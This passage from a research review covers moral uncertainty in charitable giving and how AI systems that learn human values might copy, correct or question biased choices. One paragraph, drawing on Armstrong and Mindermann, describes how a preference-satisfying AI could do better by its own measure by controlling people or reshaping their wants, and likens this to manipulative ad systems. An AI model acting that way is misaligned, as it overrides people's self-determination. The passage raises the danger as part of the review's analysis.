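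In the first of seven studies, 833 people chose either to take $1 and leave another participant 10 cents or to take 85 cents and leave the same amount. Some played a version like the one by Dana, Weber and Kuang, in which they couldn't see what the recipient would get unless they asked. The experimenters also varied what participants knew about the recipient's income. Some learned that the recipient was poor, some that the recipient was rich, and some that the recipient might be poor, rich or in between. The rest learned nothing.

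Hiding the recipient's payoff made people much less generous, but doubt about the recipient's income made them more generous. People who knew that the recipient might be poor were about as generous as people who knew the recipient *was* poor, and more generous than people who had learned nothing about income. The difference was small (0.12 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible association), but it appeared again in a second study with 1,320 people.

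The later studies help to show when doubt about impact makes people more generous:

- It isn't enough to remind people that some participants are poor. They have to face a real chance that their own recipient is.
- A 50 percent chance that the recipient was poor made people more generous, but a 10 percent chance had no significant effect.
- Doubt about whether the recipient was introverted or extroverted made no difference.
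- The experimenters had to spell the doubt out. When they told participants that the recipient was a random pick from one rich, one poor and one middle-income person, but didn't add that the recipient might therefore be poor, people gave no more than usual.

People with a 50 percent chance of facing a poor recipient behaved as if the recipient were certain to be poor. This resembles extreme ambiguity aversion, in which only the worst case counts, except that people knew the odds and a 10 percent chance did not change their behavior, as it would have if they had considered only the worst case. Kappes and colleagues suggest that people start to protect others once the chance of serious harm passes some threshold, which may be lower when the harm is physical.

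Social norms seem to follow the same pattern. In another study, participants expected others to disapprove of selfishness more when the recipient might be poor than when the payoffs were hidden. *Understanding moral wiggle room* (tho Pesch, 2023) attributes part of the fall in giving under ambiguity to looser social norms.

It is hard to say whether moral uncertainty is more like doubt about whether an act will harm someone or doubt about how bad the harm would be. A diner choosing between steak and tofu knows that a cow died for the steak. If he asks whether eating it wrongs anyone, he can answer "perhaps not" and order it, using his doubt as an excuse, as people do when an outcome is uncertain. If he instead asks how much the cow's death matters, he may realize that it could matter a great deal and order the tofu. He could think each moral view equally likely to be right in both cases.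 An experimenter could test whether the framing changes people's choices by describing the same moral doubt in these two ways. Outside the laboratory, people are rarely told how bad the worst case would be, so the excuse probably comes to mind more easily.

### Expert advice on moral questions

Costa-Gomes and Schoenegger (2023), in *Charitable Giving under Normative Uncertainty*, tested how expert advice on moral questions affects donations. It is one of the few experiments on giving in which donors are unsure about values and not just facts. Schönegger (2023), in *Moral decision-making*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that donors undervalued the advice, although it could change their donations and reduce their uncertainty. The experimenters allocated the advice at random, so the changes don't just reflect what kind of person seeks it out. Like the forum experiment by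 Chen and colleagues, this suggests that moral doubt is more than conflicting feelings, although donors may just have deferred to what respectable people think.

It is less clear why donors undervalued the advice. Someone using doubt as an excuse has a reason to avoid an expert who might resolve that doubt, just as the employer had a reason not to ask the worker's friend. But donors may also have distrusted the experts or preferred, like many of Theisen's participants, to work out their values for themselves. Only advice about whether to give at all could cost people money, so a researcher could test the excuse explanation by comparing how much they value that advice with how much they value advice about which of two charities to support.

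People sometimes accept a moral argument even when it would cost them money. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020) presented a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that failing to help distant people in need is like letting a child drown in a shallow pond. They added an argument that we have reason to distrust our preference for nearby victims because evolution explains it. Together, these arguments persuaded people to donate, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of a picture of a single child in need.

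Schönegger likewise found that moral arguments raised donations, but more demanding arguments didn't raise donations further. The arguments may have raised donors' credence that they had a duty to give, or they may have left that credence unchanged and made a duty donors already accepted harder to ignore.

### Imagined and real choices

Much of the evidence on how people balance moral considerations comes from imagined choices, such as the war dilemma and Yeo's island. In 2018, the psychologists Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets compared an imagined dilemma with a real one. In the second, participants stood before two cages of mice and believed that five mice in one cage were about to get an electric shock. The shocks were fake, but participants thought they could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse in the other cage instead.

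People who only imagined this choice were about twice as likely to refuse to press the button as people who faced it. Participants' answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas, such as trolley problems, also didn't predict who would press it, although they did partly predict how people felt and thought while deciding. Part of that failure may be because the standard dilemmas are usually about killing people rather than mice. This can't explain the difference between the real and imagined choices, since both involved mice.

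These results give us reason to distrust hypothetical answers as estimates of how many people would sacrifice one to save several, or as predictions of what a particular person would do. Comparisons between versions of a dilemma may be safer, as long as imagining the choice distorts the answers to each version in a similar way. One study by Kappes and colleagues provides some support for this. People imagined coming home from a trip with a contagious flu. They were more inclined to stay away from work when told that some colleagues might be vulnerable than when told nothing about their colleagues' health. Doubt about impact therefore had the same effect in this imagined choice as it did with real money.

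Asking people moral questions can also change what they do afterwards, even when real money is at stake. In a second version of D'Adda and colleagues' experiment, participants first said what gift was right and guessed what others would say and do. The opinions they had seen then no longer affected the average gift. The questions may have made participants think harder about their own values, or tired them out. This is a problem for any study that measures how confident people are in different moral views before asking them to give. Researchers could measure this confidence some days earlier, or check the results against a group that never answered the moral questions.

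Hypothetical questions are an especially poor way to detect excuses. Someone who imagines giving $100 to help hens loses nothing by being generous, so she has no reason to tell herself that hens may not matter.

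## Whether an AI should copy, correct or ask about human departures

An AI that learns people's values from their choices will also pick up their excuses and their sensitivity to wording. Suppose the $100 donor has an AI assistant that manages her giving. She has told it that her credence in the animals-too view is 0.3, and it has watched her send all $100 to the human charity. If the animal charity is worth 400 on the animals-too view, her gift departs from the expected-value rule. When she hands over another $100, the assistant could copy her, correct her, or show her the conflict and ask her what to do.

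### The case for copying

Philosophers disagree about how to act under moral uncertainty. An AI that moved the donor's money to the animal charity would be taking a side in that dispute against the donor. Proposals for voting-based machine ethics avoid this by having the machine learn from many people's verdicts on moral cases and combine them like votes. This gives the people who will live with the machine's decisions a say in them, even if their verdicts fit no moral theory.

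Economists have had a similar argument about welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize other economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. Preference purification means working out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned without error, and counting that as what she really wants. In one of their examples, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

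A purifier would ask what the students would choose with full information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine such a person, SuperReasoner, who otherwise has the same feelings as Joe, an ordinary man. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whatever is in front, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning, and Joe has no hidden preference to recover. Infante and colleagues think purifiers have pictured a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each of us but have never explained how that agent reasons.

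They accept that some choices are mistakes. Some energy companies sell identical electricity on complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Every customer accepts ranking these tariffs by price, so picking a more expensive one is a mistake. There is no similar agreed ranking for choosing between mugs and money, or between helping people and helping hens.

Their argument supports copying less than it might seem to, because if Joe has no settled preference, an AI that watches him has nothing stable to copy and will learn to recommend whatever the cafeteria puts at the front. Purifiers also have a reply. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. On this account, one can call a pair of choices mistaken without assuming that there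 is a flawless reasoner inside the person who made them.

### The case for correcting

People regard some of their own choices as mistakes and would not want an AI to repeat them. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer propose that an AI should aim at what people would judge if they were informed, consistent and impartial. Experiments have found people falling short in each respect. Readers of trolley dilemmas doubted the odds they were given, people facing the disease problem switched programs when the wording changed, and participants in Cologne opened only the envelope that could save them money. An AI trained on such choices would repeat these faults on a larger scale than any individual could.

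A correction can be precise. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor whose patient is unconscious. The patient once answered hypothetical questions about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model to the answers that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses. She then replaces the distortions with the values that expected utility theory requires and uses the corrected model to choose a treatment.

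An AI could also correct a risk-averse donor who treats a 0.3 chance as if it were 0.09. Restoring the 0.3 raises her value for the animal charity from 36 to 120, so her money goes there instead. This helps her if the low weight was a mistake, but if she cares more about avoiding a useless gift, as Buchak thinks a rational person may, the AI has overridden one of her values. Asking what she would judge if informed, consistent and impartial doesn't show which is true, because a cautious person can be all three.

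Kyle Bogosian has proposed building moral uncertainty into machines, so that they give weight to several moral theories. This lowers the risk of committing a machine to one false theory, but the machine still needs a rule for combining them.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces a similar choice through the economic literature. Some economists infer what people really want by assuming that it doesn't vary with context, while others assume that consumers are sovereign. An AI that corrects people relies on the assumption about context, and one that copies them relies on consumer sovereignty.

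### The case for asking

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, reads Infante and colleagues as holding that policy should aim to help people choose, not to satisfy their purified preferences. This suggests that an AI should show people where their choices conflict and let them decide what to change. The AI would also learn something that it couldn't have learned by watching them.

The statistician Leonard Savage did this to himself. The economist Maurice Allais had given him two choices, which Savage redescribed as lotteries with 100 tickets:

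| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3, and Savage at first did too. His own version of expected utility theory rules out that combination. As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is picked within each choice, and tickets 1 to 11 offer the same prizes in both choices. Savage decided that he had made an error and reversed one of his preferences. He didn't need anyone to tell him which one to reverse, and the theory couldn't have settled it, since it allows preferring gambles 1 and 3 or gambles 2 and 4.

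In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave participants Allais's problem and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. Their new answers may have been better, or they may have deferred to the last person who spoke. The order of questions can also change what people say about their own values, and an AI that asks has to put some option first, just as a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter.

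Asking also takes time, and it doesn't help the doctor with the unconscious patient. An AI that makes thousands of small decisions a day could ask about only a few of them, so it needs a way to tell which conflicts are worth raising.

### Which departures are errors

Three tests can help identify errors without assuming that any of the disputed rules is correct. A departure looks more like an error if the person withdraws it on reflection, if it depends on wording that makes no moral difference, or if it matches her own interests. The table applies these tests to six patterns from the experiments.

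| Pattern | Do people withdraw it on reflection? | Does it turn on wording? | Does it track self-interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuses | Not tested | Somewhat, since people give more when told that a recipient may be poor | Yes |
| Framing effects | Not tested for moral choices | Yes, by definition | No sign of it |
| Risk aversion | Some do after hearing an argument | Yes, in the disease problem | Not when every option benefits other people |
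| Ambiguity aversion | Many keep it even when they seem to understand the urns | Yes, for deaths as against survival | No more than with known odds |
| Following one view | People withdrew between a tenth and a third of their absolute refusals | Yes, in questions about acceptable harm | It can, if they seek out convenient arguments |
| Splitting | One defender reports that reflection leaves it intact | Yes for savings, untested for moral views | No |

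Excuses are the clearest errors, because a donor who values the animal charity less only when she could keep the money is inconsistent whichever moral view is right. In the earlier example, her choices between charities implied that she should give up $32 to send $100 to animals, but she would give up only $20. An AI could reasonably use the $32, because she set that value when she had nothing to gain. It should be more confident in this when she has exaggerated how much giving would cost her, because there is weaker evidence that people exaggerate the chance that a gift won't help.

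Framing effects clearly involve some error, but it is often unclear which, as with the mug. Wording can also carry information. If people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums, an AI that averaged their answers to the problem's two versions would be correcting a misunderstanding that the experimenters caused.

Defenders of the expected-value rule may find it hard to call risk aversion an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to be neutral about risks to moral value. Utility can be any increasing function of how good an outcome is. Suppose the donor's utility is the square root of choiceworthiness. Giving everything to people then has an expected utility of 10, and giving everything to animals has an expected utility of 0.3 × √400 = 6. Her best gift is about $86 to people and $14 to animals, with an expected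 utility of 10.07. She satisfies every axiom of the theory, yet she gives people about $86 that would go to animals if she maximized expected choiceworthiness.

Ambiguity aversion does worse on the wording test, because people's preferences about vague odds changed so much depending on whether outcomes were described as deaths or as survival. An AI therefore has little reason to copy the exact strength of anyone's aversion. But someone who thinks it is permissible to be cautious when they lack a precise probability hasn't made a mistake that an AI could point out, so this is a good thing for the AI to ask about.

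The evidence on following one view comes from people who called some act unacceptable whatever the benefits, and many of them may have had no doubts. For someone who does have doubts, an AI could describe her options differently and see whether her choice changes. If the donor gives to animals instead once she counts her humans-only view as three views, her choice depends on how the views are labelled. If she gives to the human charity either way, she is using some other rule, and the AI would have to find out which.

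### Lloyd's reply on splitting

There is reason to suspect that splitting is a mistake, because people also split when it clearly loses them money. Suppose a light flashes at random, on the left 70 percent of the time and on the right 30 percent, and you earn a dollar for each flash you predict correctly. Always guessing left earns the most on average, because it is right 70 percent of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70 percent of trials and right on the rest, which psychologists call *probability matching*. They are right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of the time. A donor who divides her money 70/30 may be applying the same habit to a moral choice.

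Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, discusses this charge with an example about saving. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put in only one-fifth. Lloyd agrees that this looks irrational, but defends moral splitting in two ways. First, the intuition for it survives reflection far better than any intuition for splitting when the facts are uncertain. Second, moral uncertainty is a different kind of problem, so a response that is irrational for facts may be rational for values.

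Lloyd is only one philosopher, reporting an intuition about a view Lloyd is defending, so the second reply matters a lot. In the full report for the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd gives three differences between the two kinds of uncertainty.

- **Comparing values.** Doubt about facts leaves a person with one scale of value, while doubt about morality leaves her with several that can't be compared.
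- **The long run.** Someone who bets on many rolls of a die will almost certainly do best by maximizing expected value, because good and bad luck even out. Moral luck doesn't even out in this way. If animals matter, they matter in every choice the donor makes.
- **Doubt about risk itself.** People can be morally unsure how cautious to be about facts. If moral doubt must get the same treatment, they are also unsure how cautious to be about moral doubt, then about *that* doubt, and so on without end.

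The point about comparing values is the most important. Lloyd denies that the donor's two views are easy to compare, even though both value the human charity at 100. One could argue that helping a person is worth more if only humans matter than if hens matter too. If a unit on the animals-too view is worth less than about 78 percent of a unit on the humans-only view, the human charity has the higher expected value. Still, most people who came to believe that hens matter would presumably not conclude that people matter less than they had thought, so treating the two 100s as equal seems more natural.

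The point about the long run proves less than Lloyd needs, because some uncertain facts also affect every bet a person will ever make, and she should still act on the odds. The endless regress is a problem for anyone who is unsure which rule to use for moral uncertainty, and few people who split their donations can be certain that splitting is right. Lloyd's reply therefore shows that the comparisons with investors and flashing lights aren't enough on their own to prove moral splitting is a mistake, but it doesn't show that people who split have good reasons for doing so.

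An AI could test for the investors' habit by changing the list of charities. Suppose the donor can choose among one human charity and four equally good animal charities. If she divides her money equally among whatever is on the list, animals will get $80. If she splits it by credence, they will still get $30.

Splitting is sometimes a mistake on every view a person holds. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. You are torn equally between Peter Singer's view that each animal's life counts the same and Shelly Kagan's view that a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe.

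| What you do with your bricks | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Put half in each shaft | 0 | 0 |

Half-blocking both shafts sends debris into them and kills every animal. An AI could correct someone who did this, and it wouldn't need to take sides between Singer and Kagan to do so. Kaczmarek and colleagues find splitting resources between causes attractive mainly when the causes don't interfere with each other and every moral view treats the decision as important. The donor's choice between charities meets the first condition and probably the second.

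### What choices alone can't reveal

The tests assume that the AI knows how the donor is making her decision, but her gift is consistent with several explanations. When she sends $100 to the human charity, she may be following the view she finds most likely, or she may be risk-averse. She may also be maximizing expected choiceworthiness and think that the animal charity is worth less than 333 even if animals matter, because 0.3 × 333 is about 100. In that last case, moving her money to animals would be a mistake by her own standards.

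Watching more gifts may not show an AI whether a donor is averse to risk or just has a low credence in the animals-too view. A donor with a credence of 0.3 and the *p*² weighting switches to the animal charity when it is worth 1,111 on that view, and so does a donor with a credence of 0.09 and no aversion to risk. Changing the charity's value therefore won't distinguish them. An AI could instead offer them a charity worth 200 on the humans-only view and nothing on the other. The risk-averse donor values it at 0.7² × 200 = 98 and stays with the human charity, while the other donor values it at 0.91 × 200 = 182 and switches to it.

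Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that choices of this kind won't reveal a person's values, however many an AI observes. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches a person's behavior and infers a *reward function*, a numerical description of what she wants. They add a *planner*, which represents everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. An explanation of her behavior pairs a reward function with a planner.

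Even if an AI knew what a person would do in every possible situation, her behavior would be consistent with every set of values. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly her behavior, because the planner could ignore what she wants and simply list what she does. Whatever the AI does on her behalf, under some reward function that fits the evidence, its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

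Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation, and find that three absurd ones are among the simplest:

| What the person wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| To do exactly what she does | With perfect rationality |
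| To avoid doing exactly what she does | By always picking what she wants least |

The absurd explanations are short because each needs little more than a description of the donor's behavior. Reversing both her values and her planner in a sensible explanation produces another of almost the same length, so an AI can't use simplicity to determine whether she wants to help people or harm them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include the strength of each bias. For instance, it would have to cover why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

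People infer one another's values every day, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. An AI needs such assumptions too. Many systems assume that people usually choose the better option and err at random. When the errors are systematic, these systems will treat a bias as a value. Other researchers have modeled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences.

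Another approach is to look at how a person reaches her decision. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think that her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his cards are better. In the first case she reasons from the cards, and in the second from Bob's behavior. If Alice is human, an AI would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

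Asking is usually easier. The assistant can ask the donor for her credence that animals matter and her exchange rate between hens and people. But her answers are also behavior, and they help only if the assistant assumes she is trying to tell the truth and roughly knows it. This is a mild assumption that people constantly make about each other.

The result also affects the case for copying. An AI can repeat the donor's past choices without any account of why she made them. But predicting how she would respond to a new charity depends on whether the AI treats her as cautious, loyal to one view or indifferent to hens. A designer who claims to have learned from the data alone has therefore still made an unstated assumption about human error.

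### Who may correct whom

Someone has to decide what an informed and consistent person would judge, and moral philosophers are the obvious candidates. Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether philosophers' intuitions are any less biased than other people's in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They showed expert moral philosophers and lay people five moral scenarios, each based on a known bias. In one, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers and toward a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in "the five swimmers being saved", and others read that it would result in "the fisherman being killed". Everyone then rated how far they agreed that he should do it.

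| Bias | Lay people | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem, in lives saved or lost | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Question about saving or about killing | Clear effect | No clear effect |
| Mental accounting | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
| Decoy option | Weak evidence of an effect | Weak evidence of an effect |
| Judging as actor or as observer | No clear effect | No clear effect |

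Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The philosophers seemed to have an advantage on the shark question. But Horvath and Wiegmann had not corrected for testing several effects, and they told a reader that the shark result would no longer be significant if they did. They also doubt that anyone could predict without experiments which biases philosophers will avoid.

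This is a good reason not to train an AI on philosophers' first reactions and call the result a correction. It counts less against their considered arguments, because the study asked only for quick judgments on short cases. Savage also first reacted to Allais's problem as ordinary people do, and he improved on that reaction by drawing up a table.

An AI could do the correcting itself, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this could lead it to take control of people. If an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences and judges that she pursues them badly, it does better by its own measure when it controls her behavior than when it leaves her alone. If it can also change what she seems to want, it may do better still by giving her wants that are easy to satisfy. A mild version already exists in advertising systems that show people manipulative ads and conclude from the sales that people like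 the products. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their mathematics does not yet include mental integrity or self-determination. A limit on correction would have to be based on those concepts, because a more accurate model of the person's preferences would only make taking over look better.

Jabarian's doubt about officials who impose their own caution on a population also applies to AI developers. A company that builds one attitude to risk into a widely used assistant makes that choice for everyone who relies on it.

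Moral choices raise a question about authority that choices about mugs and snacks don't. When economists defer to people's judgment, it is usually about those people's own welfare, which people judge fairly well. The donor is deciding how much hens count, and hens can suffer if she is wrong. This strengthens the case for challenging her, but it doesn't obviously give the assistant a right to spend her money differently, since its developers can be wrong about hens too.

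### The donor's next $100

An assistant that copies the donor sends the next $100 to the human charity. If it copies people in general, it needs a way to combine their choices. Suppose out of 100 donors like her, 60 give everything to people, 15 give everything to animals, and 25 give $70 to people and $30 to animals. The assistant would send the whole $100 to the human charity if it followed the majority, but would send $22.50 of it to animals if it averaged the gifts.

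An assistant that corrects her starts by checking for faults that nearly everyone would recognize. It checks that she understands what each charity achieves, that her answer stays the same when the charities are described differently, and that she isn't protecting her own money. If she passes, these checks give it no reason to change her decision, and to go further it has to add a rule. Under the expected-value rule, it would move all $100 to animals, or leave all of it with people if it compares the views in Lockhart's way. Under proportional splitting, it would move $30. Whichever answer it gives, it is applying a disputed philosophical theory to someone who may reject it.

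An assistant that asks begins with the number it is least sure of, which is what the animal charity would be worth if animals matter. If the donor says 250, the charity's expected value is 75 and there is no conflict to discuss. If she says 400, the assistant can explain that, by her own figures, the animal charity does more good on average but there is a 70 percent chance that her gift does none. She may change her mind or say she can't accept that chance. The assistant can then ask what she would do if the animal charity helped more hens, so that it was worth 600 or 2,500.

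| Gives to animals at 400? | At 600? | At 2,500? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | She is wary of her own vague credence, or 400 was too high |
| No | No | Yes | She is averse to risk |
| No | No | No | She follows the view she finds most likely |

If she is risk-averse, the assistant has no good ground for overruling her and should send the money to the human charity. If her credence is vague or her 400 was a guess, it would help to go over that number with her again. If she wouldn't give to animals even at 2,500, the assistant can ask whether she would still choose the human charity if she counted her humans-only view as three separate views.

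## How AI systems handle moral uncertainty and human bias

The donor's assistant is imaginary, but researchers have built small systems that do parts of its job. Some learn what people value from their choices, and others combine moral theories that a designer has programmed in. Most date from 2020 to 2023 and are far simpler than current language models. But their designers had to decide explicitly how to handle disagreement, hesitation and bias, so it is easier to see which human departures remain in the systems.

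### Treating disagreement as doubt

Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) set out to build an AI whose moral uncertainty would mirror the moral divisions in a society, in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*. They kept the formula for maximizing expected choiceworthiness but redefined credence, the weight on a moral view, as the share of the population that holds that view.

Martinho and colleagues used data from 99 Dutch car commuters, who each supported or opposed 16 transport policies. A policy could raise or lower the vehicle tax by €300 a year, the daily commute by 20 minutes, serious traffic injuries by 100 a year and traffic deaths by five a year. They fitted a *latent class model*, which identifies groups of people with similar priorities when it isn't known in advance who belongs to which group. It finds the group sizes, and each group's weights on tax, time, injuries and deaths, that best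 explain the answers. A standard statistical criterion favored at least four groups, but the researchers chose three because more would have been hard to interpret.

| Group | Share of population | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Financially driven | 14% | Lower tax |
| Want-it-alls | 65% | All four, especially fewer serious injuries |
| Efficient | 22% | Shorter commute, then lower tax and fewer injuries |

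The AI scores a policy by multiplying its value for each group by the group's share and adding the results. One of the 16 policies shortens the commute and cuts the tax, but causes more serious injuries and five more deaths a year. Another also shortens the commute and causes more serious injuries, but it raises the tax and prevents five deaths.

| Policy | Financially driven | Want-it-alls | Efficient | Combined score |
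|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax, more deaths | 1.39 | −0.52 | 2.88 | 0.48 |
| Higher tax, fewer deaths | −2.61 | 0.37 | 1.56 | 0.21 |

The AI prefers the tax cut, although the largest group, 65 percent of the population, prefers fewer deaths. This is because the two smaller groups have stronger preferences, and the weighted sum includes the strength of each preference. An AI that acted only on the most common view, an approach similar to My Favorite Theory, would choose fewer deaths.

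The smaller groups may not actually care more. The model measures the strength of a preference against the randomness in a group's answers, so people who consistently apply one simple rule appear to have strong preferences. Commuters who look only at the tax bill may get extra influence just because they are easy to predict. Comparing groups of people therefore raises the same problem as comparing values across moral views.

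Martinho and colleagues compared their AI, which divides people into three groups, with one that used a single set of weights for everybody. In this data, the two disagreed on only 85 of 5,000 random pairs of policies. In three of the sharper disagreements, the three-group AI chose the safer policy and the other AI chose the one that saved time.

This approach is closest to copying. It keeps people's sensitivity to stakes but also their self-interest, because the participants would have paid the tax and driven the commute themselves. It also hides individual doubt. The AI would be uncertain if half the commuters were certain of one view and half of another, but it would be certain if every commuter were torn between the two views in the same way, because the model would find a single group.

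### People who change their answers

Models of this kind treat inconsistency in a person's answers as random error. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how inconsistent people are when nothing relevant has changed. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each they made 60 choices about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the choices appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a new order. In the larger of the two studies, 52 of 82 recruits gave enough answers to analyze.

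In one controversial choice between two patients, the first would gain 10 years of life and the second 20. But the first had waited two years longer and had an elderly dependent, while the second was obese. Fifty-three percent of answers favored the first patient.

On the three controversial questions, people gave their own usual answer 86 to 88 percent of the time, compared with more than 99 percent on the uncontroversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six questions the same way every time. Judging by the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would differ about 17 to 20 percent of the time. Researchers who survey people's moral preferences for use in AI systems almost always ask each question only once.

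Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. In the example above, people took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that broke with their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. They could change an answer before confirming it, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Changes were more common when a person's other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person from different days agreed on 80 percent of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73 percent. Some of this disagreement comes from the method, because even an artificial participant with a fixed rule produced models that agreed only 89 percent of the time. The models of different people were also trained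 on more data, so the gap between 73 and 80 percent is hard to interpret. Still, an AI that copied a person's answers from one day would sometimes give the kidney to a different patient than an AI that copied the same person's answers from another day.

If the AI records only which patient she usually picks, it misses that the choice was close. It could instead treat a changed answer as a reason to ask. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a later interview study, shows that asking can change the answer. Two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of how good life after the transplant would be.

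A program can ask people fewer questions by choosing each one based on their earlier answers, a method called active learning. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), how well this works depends on the program's assumptions about people's preferences and on how much their answers vary. The method therefore has trouble with people who waver on close decisions, even though they would be the most useful people to question.

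### People who would rather flip a coin

Participants in these kidney studies had to pick a patient. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, let some participants flip a coin instead. In their first study, 62 people had the coin option for 15 choices between patients, and 60 people did not. Those who had the option used it in about 30 percent of their answers.

Researchers often assume that a person who can't decide is indifferent. If so, discarding the coin flips, or counting each one as half a vote for each patient, should be harmless. The table shows the share of votes for the more popular patient under each method.

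| How people voted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% |
| Coin allowed, flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin allowed, each flip counted as two half-votes | 77% |

Neither method reproduces the result of a forced choice. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who had to choose must have picked the more popular patient in about 71 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have flipped a coin. Many people who flipped a coin therefore probably leaned one way but didn't think the reason was good enough to decide who got a kidney. In one of McElfresh and colleagues' examples, the two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the patient who drank less, while most people who could flip a coin did so. An AI that learned from the forced choices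 would discriminate against the heavier drinker over a difference that most people would rather ignore.

A second study tested five explanations for why people flip the coin. The 132 participants who could flip it each made 40 choices, and 106 flipped it at least once. For each of those 106, McElfresh and colleagues looked for the explanation that best fitted half of that person's answers.

| The person flips the coin when | People it fitted best |
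|---|---|
| the patients seem about equally deserving | 29 |
| both patients seem highly deserving | 22 |
| one patient seems *much* more deserving | 11 |
| neither patient seems deserving enough | 8 |
| neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A comparison model fit the other 36 people better, usually a neural network that had mostly memorized their answers. The exact counts are unreliable because there were only 20 answers to fit for each person, but no single explanation covers everyone. The third one looks strange, but these people may have thought that even a patient with a much weaker claim deserved some chance.

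Someone who flips a coin to make a moral choice may be unsure which option is right, but may also be certain that a lottery is the fairest method, or just want to avoid responsibility. An AI that copies people would have to flip coins too, while one that asks them why could distinguish these cases. If a survey forces people to choose an option, the AI's data won't show that anyone hesitated.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked language models to choose who should receive a kidney, with a coin flip as one option. It warns that a model choosing firmly in such cases may convey more confidence than a person would.

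### Moral theories that vote

Another approach uses no human choices. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, the AI researchers Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained programs to act on several moral theories at once. In reinforcement learning, a program normally learns by trial and error how to get more of a single reward, but here each theory has its own reward.

The programs faced trolley problems on a small grid. In one version, ten people might be on the main track, and the program could do nothing, divert the trolley toward two people, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the program causes, and treats pushing the man as the worst.

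| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

The expected-value rule's choice depends on the scales of the theories' scores, which are arbitrary. With the original scores and a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the rule favors diverting the trolley, which scores −1.5, compared with −2.5 for pushing and −5 for doing nothing. Multiplying every utilitarian score by 1,000 would make pushing the best option. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tried two methods meant to make a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on its scale.

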